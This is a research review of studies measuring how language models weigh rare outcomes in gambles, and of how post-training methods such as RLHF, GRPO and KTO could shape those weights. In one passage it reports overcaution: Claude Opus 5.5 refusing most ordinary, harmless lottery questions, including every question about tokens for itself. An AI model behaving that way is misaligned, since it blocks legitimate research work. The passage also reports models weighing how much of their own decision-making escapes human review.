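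Payne measured framing effects, or how choices about gains differed from choices about losses, and didn't estimate decision weights. The effects depended heavily on the scenario. In the sporting scenario, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and under 1% of the time when the score was level. The pattern reversed in the career scenario, where the models chose safer options more often when facing a loss. The business merger scenario produced almost no difference. The effects disappeared when Payne gave the models only the mathematics.

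The sporting result can be explained without prospect theory, however. When the score is tied with two minutes left, a guaranteed half-point wins the championship, while a 25% chance of two points probably doesn't. A team that trails by 15 points has little to lose, and coaches in that position usually gamble. The two versions therefore differ in situation as well as framing. The three options also have equal expected values, so a model that normally chooses by expected value can choose based on the story instead.

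Wang and colleagues used the Vietnamese lists again and did report a fit for each model. They posed each of the 35 choices 256 times and fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the choice rates. The fourth column below shows the average gap between predicted and actual rates. The last shows McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the formula predicts no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty.

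| Model | γ | Implied weight on a 10% chance | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 19% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 16% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 14% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 13% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 12% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | 0.14% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.03% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

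Wang and colleagues count a fit as reliable if the average error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. The fits for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B don't meet these criteria. Of the five models whose fits do, three have a γ below 1, and the other two seem to ignore a 10% chance almost completely.

Those last two estimates probably do not describe decision weights. With the fitted parameters for Qwen2.5-7B and the amounts that Jia and colleagues used in the first list, the formula predicts that the model will choose the safer gamble 66% of the time, whether the rival prize is $34 or $850. The parameters for GPT-5-Mini give about 68% in both cases. A chooser who gives a 10% chance no weight would behave like this, but so would one who picks the safer option two times in three without taking much notice of the numbers. Wang and colleagues' choice rule also has no k to capture noisy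 choice, so any indecision affects the estimates of the other parameters.

Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers like those in the human experiments, so they switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values. The estimates therefore describe how the models choose without the reasoning or calculation they might otherwise have used.

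Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", matched to the probabilities each model had assigned to them. Utility curvature stayed fairly steady in most models. Loss aversion and γ changed much more, and γ generally rose, which means less overweighting of small chances or more underweighting. Mistral-7B's estimates changed so much that some reached the limits of the permitted range, while those of Qwen2.5-32B were steadier but still shifted. Because the phrases were matched to each model's own interpretation, misread odds cannot explain all of these changes. But the formula fitted the choices poorly even when the probabilities were given as numbers, and some of the change may only reflect how imprecisely those choices had determined γ.

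### The move towards expected value

By 2026, many models were choosing by expected value on simple gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine post-trained models 50/50 gambles over amounts from £0.20 to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The other four were less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, took the gamble 32% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 23% of the time when it had the lower.

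Marks and Vollberg estimated the models' loss aversion at between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. Their formula had a pseudo-R² as high as 0.81, but the gambles had even odds, so the results don't measure how much weight the models give rare outcomes.

The researchers also asked the models how it would feel to win or lose each amount. When a model saw one amount at a time, it rated large and small sums nearly the same. When two of the models saw all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. Choices always involve a comparison, which may be one reason they follow the numbers more closely than ratings of single outcomes do.

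The fullest record of how models have changed is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The study gave fifteen OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The sure amount ran from 5 to 15, and each model answered every question 50 times. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens and is indifferent at 10. If they take the sure option when indifferent, their measured certainty equivalent is about 9.5, so this figure counts as risk-neutral.

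Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and to an almost neutral 9.49 in GPT-5.6. It rose less steadily in the smaller models. In the smallest size, it fell from 8.97 in the earliest generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4 before recovering. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

The answers also became more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues asked four recent models the same question repeatedly, then varied the order of the options, the answer format and the wording. One variation listed all eleven sure amounts in a single prompt instead of giving each its own prompt.

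| Model | Spread of the certainty equivalent over repeated runs, in tokens | Shift between joint and separate prompts, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 |

The measures that the paper labels "stability" are of how much the answers vary, so a larger number means a less stable model. The paper says in one sentence that Opus 5 is substantially more stable than the others, but its figures show the opposite.

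Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the two trends have the same cause. A model that calculates the expected value gets the same number however the choice is worded, so it will be both neutral and consistent. In support of this, they found that the early models came closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

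The older models could already do the arithmetic, though. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and used two other language models to classify the explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and it was rarely wrong. They usually calculated which option was better on average, then chose differently because of something in the scenario.

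In six of the seven families, all but GLM, the newer model went against expected value less often than the older one. Older models also tended to discuss the situation before answering, even when they chose the option with the higher expected value. Among answers that chose that option, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The change seems to be in what the models treat as relevant, but Mikaelson and colleagues do not establish which part of training produced it.

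### Larger stakes and other people's money

Models that are risk-neutral about tokens are not always risk-neutral about money. In another experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, the gamble paid either 50% or 150% of its expected value, with equal probability, and the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every amount, while the four frontier models grew more cautious as the amounts rose.

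| Model | Discount from expected value at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Decision weights are a poor explanation for a discount that grows with the stakes. A chooser who gives a 50% chance of a gain the human weight of 42%, and has no utility curvature, would value the largest gamble at $9.2 million, 8% below its expected value. That matches GPT-5.6 Sol's valuation, but this chooser would also discount the $10 gamble by 8%, because the weight depends on the odds and not on the sum. Utility curvature does make the discount grow. A person with $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, would discount the $10 gamble by almost nothing and the $10 million one by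 about 13%.

Some models' choices also depended on who received the payoff. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 7.98 when the tokens were for a person, compared with 9.10 when they were for the model itself and 9.48 when they were for another AI. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 for itself to 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B showed no meaningful difference. Telling the models that the tokens would be exchanged for computing power, money or changes to a system's behaviour usually made their choices more cautious too. Of the 20 reliable shifts that Mikaelson and colleagues found, 18 were towards the sure amount.

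### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend among the frontier models. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, including a choice of crops, a pension fund and an AI system's own degree of autonomy. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash departed clearly from risk neutrality only in the pension fund scenario.

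In the autonomy scenario, one framework guarantees that the AI may make a fixed share of its decisions without human review. The other has an even chance of allowing 80% or 10%, for an average of 45%. In one published answer, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14%. It acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average but wrote that more independence was not a goal in itself and that an error-prone framework was a bad one to work under. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the gamble's 45% average with a guaranteed 34% and chose the gamble.

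On the pension fund, Opus 5 argued that falling short of the money owed to retired teachers would do more harm than an equal surplus would do good. This argument is about the value of the outcomes, and expected utility theory allows a loss to matter more than an equal gain. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reveal the cause of its choice. If Opus 5's explanation is accurate, its caution did not come from distorted odds. An agent that reasons this way may be preferable to one that tries to maximise its own autonomy, although its behaviour is harder to predict from simple gambles.

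Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, compared with 69% when the tokens were for a person and a smaller share when they were for another AI. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of questions about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions.

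Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. It also refused up to a third of the questions about some gambles with no story attached. This pattern suggests that the wording triggered the refusals. Refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the safe option, though the paper describes the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. They came with a code from a safety filter that gave no reason, so Mikaelson and colleagues could not investigate further. How Opus 5.5 would weigh a gamble if it answered is unknown.

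Because every gamble in the benchmark is 50/50, these results don't measure how models weigh rare outcomes. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that very unlikely but extreme outcomes may be the most important ones for safety. A model that multiplies payoffs by 0.5 can just as easily multiply them by 0.01, so if it generally calculated this way, its weights would be close to the true odds at every probability. But the experiments with larger sums show that models stop calculating this way under some conditions, and a 1% chance of a fortune might be one of them.

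### A 1% chance of $10 million

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested whether post-trained language models overweight rare outcomes in risky choices. They started with 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that passed tests of economic reasoning and answered consistently enough to score.

Small gambles barely distinguished the models. Fish and colleagues first offered 25%, 50% and 75% chances of $10 against sure amounts in steps of a dollar. They scored each model by the average gap between its certainty equivalents and the gambles' expected values, as a share of the prize. Fourteen of the 29 models had the same score, −0.017. A model that goes by expected value gets this score if it takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $10, because its certainty equivalent is then recorded as $4.50, halfway between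 $4 and $5. Many models treated the question as a math problem. Their answers began to differ only when the stakes reached about $1,000.

The larger set contains 20%, 50% and 80% chances of $1,000, a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion. The prompts present each choice as a request for advice from someone who has received the offer. For the two rare prizes, the sure amounts run from 10% to 120% of expected value, which is $10,000 to $120,000 for the $10 million prize. Fish and colleagues asked each question 30 times, 15 of them with the options reversed.

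The list's upper limit would hide strong overweighting. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued a 1% chance of $400 at three times its expected value. A model that did the same with the $10 million prize would choose the gamble in every row, so the list would show only that the model's certainty equivalent was above $120,000. The formula fitted to human choices values this lottery even higher, at about $370,000, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimated utility exponent of 0.88. The formula may well fail for people at this scale too, since it was fitted to choices over a few hundred dollars.

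In practice, the models seem to have valued the lotteries below their expected value instead. Fish and colleagues published one score per model, averaged over all five lotteries, with no separate result for the two 1% chances. The score is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the expected value. A model that follows expected value and takes the sure amount in a tie would score about −0.03. The actual scores range from −0.05 for Grok 4.3 to −0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a mean of −0.32.

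On average, the models probably valued the rare prizes well below expected value. If they valued the three ordinary lotteries at expected value, they must have valued the 1% chances at only about a fifth of theirs to produce a mean of −0.32. If they valued the ordinary lotteries 20% below expected value, they must have valued the 1% chances at half of theirs. For the 1% chances to be at the top of the list, the models would have had to value the ordinary lotteries at about a third of expected value, or some $165 for an even chance of $1,000. That seems implausible, since the models price an even chance of $10 almost exactly at its expected value.

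Results for the GPT-5 series suggest an even sharper split. Seven of its nine models scored between −0.35 and −0.39. A model would score in this range if it followed expected value on the three ordinary lotteries and took every sure amount on the other two, even $10,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million. Other combinations of choices give the same average, so only the results for each lottery could confirm this pattern.

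Fish and colleagues also quote three models' answers when offered a choice between the $10 million lottery and a sure $30,000. Grok 4.20 chose the lottery because of its higher expected value. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $30,000, with emphasis in both answers on the 99% chance of getting nothing from the lottery.

A model that takes a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million may not be underweighting that chance. With correct weights and utility x^α, it would prefer the sure money whenever α is below about 0.79. Even if it gave the 1% chance the human weight of 5.5%, it would still take the money if α were below 0.5. A large prize makes underweighting especially hard to separate from diminishing utility, because the tenth million plausibly matters much less than the first. Testing smaller prizes at the same odds would help, as would testing a 99% chance of the same $10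 million.

The table below lists the main studies, all of which give the model the odds instead of having it learn them from experience.

| Study | Models in the main results | Smallest stated probability | Evidence on decision weights | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 10% | γ of 0.76, 0.88 and 1.18 | No spare choices to test it |
| Ross and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | Not stated; 10% in the sample prompt | None for gains; strong inverse S for losses in GPT-4 Turbo | R² of 0.92 and 0.99 |
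| Payne, 2025 | 5 | 25% in the sporting example | Framing effects only | No curve fitted |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 7 | 10% | γ from 0.58 to 3.65 | Pseudo-R² of 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Marks and Vollberg, 2026 | 9 | 50% | Loss aversion only | Pseudo-R² up to 0.81 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues, 2026 | 9, plus 15 OpenAI models | 50% | Risk aversion only | No curve fitted |
| Fish and colleagues, 2026 | 29 | 1% | Risk aversion only, averaged over five lotteries | No curve fitted |

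The largest gap in the evidence is on losses. Among these studies, only Ross and colleagues estimated a weighting curve for losses, using two models from the GPT-4 generation. The 1% chances in Fish and colleagues' study are all chances of winning.

### Lottery scores and advice on real dilemmas

Fish and colleagues tested whether a model's attitude to lotteries predicts what it does elsewhere. They used 508 dilemmas that 254 people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Each model wrote advice, and another language model judged which of two answers was riskier. The models also rated pairs of answers to the same dilemmas, one from the relatively bold Grok 4.20 and one from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra.

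Scores on the small and large lotteries predicted neither the advice models gave nor the advice they preferred. A standard psychological questionnaire did better, although it asks how likely the respondent would be to do things like take a skydiving class. Questionnaire scores accounted for 28% of the variation in which advice the models preferred, compared with 5% for the small lotteries. With each extra point on the seven-point questionnaire scale, models recommended the riskier course about five percentage points more often. The user's own questionnaire score had no detectable effect, so the models don't appear to have matched their advice to the user's taste for risk.

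The human results were similar but weaker. People's questionnaire scores predicted which advice they preferred but explained less than 2% of the variation. Their choices between real-money lotteries did not predict which advice they preferred, and neither measure predicted the advice they wrote themselves.

Fish and colleagues later tried seven newer models. Two failed the tests of competence and consistency. The other five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fit the relationship between questionnaire answers and advice found in the first 29.

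The small lotteries could have predicted little, since half the models had the same score. The larger ones separated the models, but in a different order from the questionnaire. Most Claude models, for example, were relatively adventurous on the questionnaire but relatively cautious with large sums. Claude Opus 5 rated white-water rafting in a spring flood 5 out of 7 but took the $30,000. Fish and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire measures openness to new experiences while the lotteries measure financial caution, and many of the dilemmas may depend more on openness.

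With only 29 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so a modest link between lottery choices and advice could have gone undetected. Many of the models also come from the same few families, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

It is still unclear whether the weight a model gives rare outcomes in lotteries carries over to its advice. The lottery score averages a model's caution over odds from 1% to 80%, so two models with the same score could give a 1% chance very different weights. The example dilemma also gives no odds, so a model that advises against a new career may be estimating a high chance of failure. Testing this would require dilemmas with a stated small chance of serious harm and a decision weight measured separately for each model.

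## How post-training could change the weight given to rare outcomes

Lottery experiments on fully trained models cannot show which part of training produced the models' choices. But the possible causes, such as training on human text or on arithmetic, would not all lead to the same choices.

### Imitating human text

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both teach a model to reproduce examples. If 70% of the example answers to a question favor a long shot, the model that fits them best will choose it 70% of the time, whether or not it is the better option. Training on text by people with inverse-S probability weights should therefore produce a model that overweights both rare gains and rare losses. If pretraining text causes this pattern, the base model should already show it.

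Training may change the weight a model gives to rare outcomes even without human opinions about risk. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, with no ordinary language. In one version, each probability appeared about as often as English phrases express it, and the sums of money followed the pattern of debits from UK bank accounts. About half the probabilities in that distribution are below 5% or above 95%, compared with a tenth if all probabilities were equally likely.

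Zhu and colleagues then extracted the network's internal representation of each probability and reduced it to a single number. Plotted against the true probabilities, these numbers formed an inverse S with a γ of 0.58, close to the human value of 0.61. Versions trained on evenly spread probabilities, or on equations with the answers removed, showed less distortion. The first version was probably more distorted because it had more practice telling extreme probabilities apart than telling 45% from 55%.

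Arithmetic-GPT does not make choices, however, so Zhu and colleagues compared it with people by fitting a regression that predicts human choices from its representations. The regression explained 71% of the variation in a large set of risky choices, while prospect theory explained 52%. But the version trained on evenly spread probabilities explained 69%, so the inverse S seems to add little to the prediction.

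In the same study, the representations of Llama 3 70B, a post-trained model, explained 66% of the variation in human choices, but the model's own answers to the same problems explained only 14%. Post-training could therefore change how a model uses its representation of the odds without changing the representation itself.

### Learning from raters' judgements

Suppose a user asks whether to pay $10 for full insurance against a 1% chance of losing $400. Answer A recommends the insurance and answer B advises against it. The expected loss is $4, so B is better by $6 on average. But a rater who applies the human weights for losses treats the 1% chance as about 4%. If dollars count at face value, the risk seems as bad as losing $16, and A looks better by $6.

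Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates the rewards of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose each dollar of perceived advantage adds 0.2 to the difference in reward. For the rater with distorted weights, the difference is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so this rater prefers A 77% of the time. For a rater who goes by expected value, the difference is −1.2, so this rater prefers A 23% of the time. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices. If raters prefer A 77% of the time, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2, and the reward model gives the recommendation to insure a higher score.

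The next step of training can exaggerate this preference. RLHF raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the best solution as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it ends up recommending insurance 77% of the time, just as the raters do. If β is 0.3, it does so 98% of the time. DPO can reach the same solution.

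Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observed a model exaggerating the bias in its training preferences. They paired a sound answer with a biased one for questions that tempt people into errors such as anchoring, then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Their model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.8% of the time after training on the simulated preferences, even though 25% of the labels had favoured sound answers. Horter and colleagues did not test probability weighting, but raters' distorted probability weights would enter the reward model in the same way.

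They also found a partial remedy, which was to have another language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and to give the suspect ones less influence in training. This raised the share of sound answers to 67.6%, but it did almost nothing for biases that the judging model could barely detect. A developer using it against overweighting would need a judge that can detect when a rater has given a 1% risk too much weight.

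Careless mistakes would do less damage than systematic ones, because random errors shrink the difference in reward without reversing it. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets were systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

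An algorithm that infers people's goals from their behaviour can do worse than one that learns nothing if it mistakes a systematic bias for random error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this with simulated people whose goals and biases they knew. One of the simulated biases resembles overweighting of rare outcomes. It raises every probability to a power and rescales the results, so that with a power of 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 9%. With a correct model of this bias, the algorithm could infer people's goals better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour.

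*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) describes a related error. A learner that assumes its raters maximise expected utility may mistake distorted weights for strong feelings about outcomes. In the insurance example, it would infer that losing $400 is four times as bad as it really is. It would then treat an even chance of that loss as 50 times as bad as a 1% chance. The rater gives an even chance a weight of 45%, so finds it only about 11 times as bad. In a simulated navigation task, a learner that allowed for distorted weights inferred a better reward function, but the experiment involved no human raters.

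Raters who weight probabilities as people typically do should also make a model favour long shots. They value a 1% chance of winning $400 at about $22, so under the same assumptions they would prefer advice to take that chance over a sure $10 about 92% of the time. Imitating text should lead to the same choices, but if raters are the cause, the preference for long shots should appear or strengthen during preference optimisation.

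It is uncertain whether raters give rare outcomes the same weight when they judge advice to someone else as when they choose for themselves. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, people's choices between real-money lotteries did not predict which advice they preferred.

### Penalising harm

Developers also train models to avoid answers that could lead to harm. A model that penalizes bad outcomes heavily can give the same insurance advice without distorting the odds. Suppose training makes a model treat a $400 loss as four times as bad as it is but doesn't change how it treats a $10 premium. A 1% chance of the loss then seems as bad to the model as a certain loss of $16, so it recommends the insurance, even though its decision weight is still 1%.

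The difference shows up in other choices. The penalty gives the model no reason to favour a 1% chance of a gain. It also makes the model more likely to avoid a gamble with an almost certain loss, whereas people with inverse-S weights tend to take the gamble in the hope of escaping the loss. This explanation works only if the penalty falls mainly on serious losses. If it multiplied every loss by four, it would multiply the premium too, and the model would still go without insurance.

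Raters could also apply a cruder penalty that ignores the odds, marking down any answer that accepts a serious risk. A model may then learn to respond to a 0.1% chance of harm as it does to a 10% chance. In a test with only losses, this would look like extreme overweighting of small probabilities, but the model would still show no attraction to rare gains.

Some answers fit this account. In Fish and colleagues' questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a risky activity the lowest possible rating, writing that "my core programming is based on safety and risk avoidance". The same model turned down the 1% chance of $10 million, although diminishing utility could also explain that.

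### Rewarding correct calculations

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach a model to calculate expected values step by step. Given a 1% chance of gaining or losing $400, it will then multiply $400 by 0.01 and get $4. If it chooses by that result, it weights each outcome by its true probability. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares paired open models and finds signs that training in mathematical reasoning pushes choices in this direction, while other training stages seem to have limited effect.

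Arithmetic-GPT was trained on little besides expected-value calculations and still developed a distorted representation of probability, so practice with these calculations is not enough by itself to prevent the distortion. But Arithmetic-GPT had to produce each result without writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write out every step, so its answer depends less on an imprecise internal representation of probabilities such as 1%.

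A model also has to base its choice on the calculation, which the older models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested often failed to do. In one answer from Fish and colleagues' study, the model rejected the $10 million lottery partly on the grounds that the user could not repeat the gamble often enough for the results to approach the average. Rewarding correct calculations does not teach a model whether to accept that argument.

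### Why averaging rewards does not distort the odds

Most reinforcement learning aims to maximise the mean reward. Suppose an action ends in disaster with probability p. If the reward is r_bad after a disaster and r_good otherwise, the mean is

J = (1 − p) × r_good + p × r_bad = r_good − p × (r_good − r_bad)

The average reward is a straight line in p, the probability of the bad outcome. If r_good is 1 and r_bad is −99, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the average reward by one unit, whether the risk rises from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%. A larger penalty makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. Averaging weights every outcome by its probability, so an inverse-S curve must come from the labels or the data.

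Averaging rewards over thousands of conversations doesn't correct distorted labels either. When a rater judges advice about a 1% risk, nobody plays out the gamble during training. The reward is for the advice, and it can depend on the stated odds in any way. In the insurance example, the advantage of recommending insurance is 0.2 × (400 × w(p) − 10), where w(p) is the rater's weighting curve, and averaging leaves that curve unchanged.

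Some popular algorithms maximise a transformed success rate, and one of these transformations looks like a human weighting curve. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed training in which every answer is either right or wrong. REINFORCE, a basic method, maximises the probability of a right answer. Rejection sampling, which trains only on right answers, roughly maximises the logarithm of that probability. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, roughly maximises the arcsine of the probability's square root. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the GRPO curve turns a 1% success rate into 6.4% and a 99% rate into 93.6%.

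The probability in Davis and Recht's analysis is the model's own chance of answering a question correctly, so the analysis does not imply that GRPO teaches a model to overweight rare outcomes. Because the curve always rises with this probability, the best policy for any one question is still to be right as often as possible. The transformation only affects how much progress on one question counts in training compared with progress on another.

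GRPO can depart from mean reward in a different way when rewards vary in size. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 answers earn the same reward and the last leads to a loss, that last answer scores about −3.9, whether the loss is $400 or $400 million. This would make a model less sensitive to the size of a rare loss, which is the opposite of exaggerated caution.

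Another exception is training that rewards only the best of several attempts. If each of ten attempts has a 1% chance of a prize, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%, so a long shot counts almost ten times as much as it should. A 1% chance of a loss counts for almost nothing, because the best attempt is a loss only if all ten are. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates the effect with a reward that is largest just below a limit and drops to zero above it. As more attempts are scored together, the best policy moves closer to the limit, where it fails more often but has a better chance of producing one excellent result. A model trained this way might take too many long shots, but this training wouldn't lead it to buy too much insurance.

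### Reinforcement learning with human weights built in

Developers can also put w(p) into the objective deliberately, as Prashanth and colleagues did. In their example, people usually prefer a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million to a sure gain of $1, but prefer a sure loss of $1 to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. Both options have the same mean reward in each case, so an ordinary algorithm that maximizes mean reward would rank them equally.

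The method runs a policy many times, ranks the results and weights each one by its rank. If all the results are gains, the best of 100 gets a weight of about w(0.01), where w is the probability weighting function. With γ = 0.61, the value estimated from human choices, that weight is 5.5%, compared with 1% in an ordinary average.

*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) derives a more direct way to train on such an objective. The rule adjusts the influence of each result using the slope of w at the relevant probability. For human weights on gains, the slope is about 3.1 at 1% and 0.5 at 50%, so a small change in a 1% chance has about six times the influence of the same change in a 50% chance. If w(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere, and if payoffs are also taken at face value, the rule becomes the standard policy gradient. Lepel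 and Barakat assume that the designer already knows w(p), for example from surveys or behavioural studies, so the algorithm does not learn it from experience.

Distorted weights also make planning harder. Suppose a prize requires two successes in a row, each with a 10% chance. Human weights give the overall 1% chance a weight of 5.5%. But they give each 10% chance a weight of about 18.6%, so weighting the stages separately and multiplying gives 3.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can value a long task one step at a time because expected values combine consistently across steps. Values calculated with distorted weights don't, and the best policy may have to choose at random between actions.

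### KTO and its missing weighting function

The name of KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suggests that it too would train human attitudes to risk. KTO is a preference method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the starting model:

r = ln(current probability / starting probability)

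If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is about 0.69. KTO treats r as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, which reflects how far training has moved the model as a whole. Training increases the value of each answer, which is σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable and σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable. Here σ is the logistic function, and β controls how quickly the value levels off.

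This S-shaped curve resembles prospect theory's value function, in which each additional gain or loss matters less than the last. Ethayarajh and colleagues include separate multipliers for desirable and undesirable answers, so a developer can add loss aversion, but both are 1 by default. In their experiments, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

Ethayarajh and colleagues left the probability weighting function, w(p), out of KTO because people don't see the full probability distribution of a language model's answers. A rater who sees one answer doesn't know whether the model would give it half the time or once in a million, so the rater has no known probability to distort.

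KTO does not necessarily produce a model that gambles like a person. Its gains and losses are changes in the probability of an answer, and its formula does not include the amounts of money in a lottery. KTO trains the model to maximise expected value if raters label every expected-value answer as desirable, or to choose long shots if raters prefer those. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO and PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) belong to the same family of methods, so KTO is not the only one that resembles prospect theory.

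The paper's term "risk-neutral" can also mislead. It refers to a straight line that Ethayarajh and colleagues used in place of the S-shaped curve. With this change, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1. That result concerns how well the model learned from its labels and is not evidence that neutrality towards lotteries damages reasoning.

A later method does add an inverse S. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) assume that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce a particular answer in much the same way that they misjudge probabilities in choices about money. They argue that PPO and GRPO already contain a special case of this distortion, because both limit the effect of large changes in a word's probability. But the rare event in their theory is an unusual piece of text, and even a common answer can describe a very rare disaster.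 They tested the method on instruction following and mathematics, but not on choices between gambles. On mathematics, a model trained with their method scored 59.3%, the same as one trained with standard GRPO on fresher data, so this kind of inverse S did not prevent it from learning to calculate.

### Telling the causes apart

Four choices can distinguish most of these causes. The table assumes the human weights used earlier, payoffs valued at face value, and a harm penalty that makes a $400 loss seem several times worse but doesn't affect small payments.

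| Cause | Pays $10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400? | Takes a 1% chance of $400 over a sure $10? | Takes a sure $380 over a 99% chance of $400? | Pays $390 to avoid a 99% chance of losing $400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human weights, from text or raters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heavy penalty on serious losses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Calculating expected value | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rewarding the best of ten attempts | No | Yes | No | No |

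Only inverse-S weighting predicts that a person will both buy overpriced insurance and take an unfavorable long-shot bet. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study would have done both.

Ruling out an unusual utility curve requires the 99% choices. Someone for whom each further dollar won or lost matters more than the last would also take both the insurance and the long shot, but would give the opposite of the human answers at 99%.

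The four choices cannot show whether a model learned human weights from text or from raters, because both explanations predict the same choices. To find out, researchers need to test the same model before and after preference optimisation. They should also avoid describing the long shot as a bet, because training may have taught the model to discourage gambling whatever the odds. Its refusal to recommend a lottery ticket could then hide an inverse-S weighting curve. A choice between a sure $10 refund and a claim with a 1% chance of paying $400 offers the same payoffs without the association with gambling.

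## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Several developers publish a base model alongside its post-trained version, so researchers can ask both the same questions. Any difference in the answers shows the effect of post-training as a whole, but rarely which stage caused it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, notes that Meta doesn't release checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) for its Llama models, so comparing the base and finished models shows only the combined effect of RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on answer formats.

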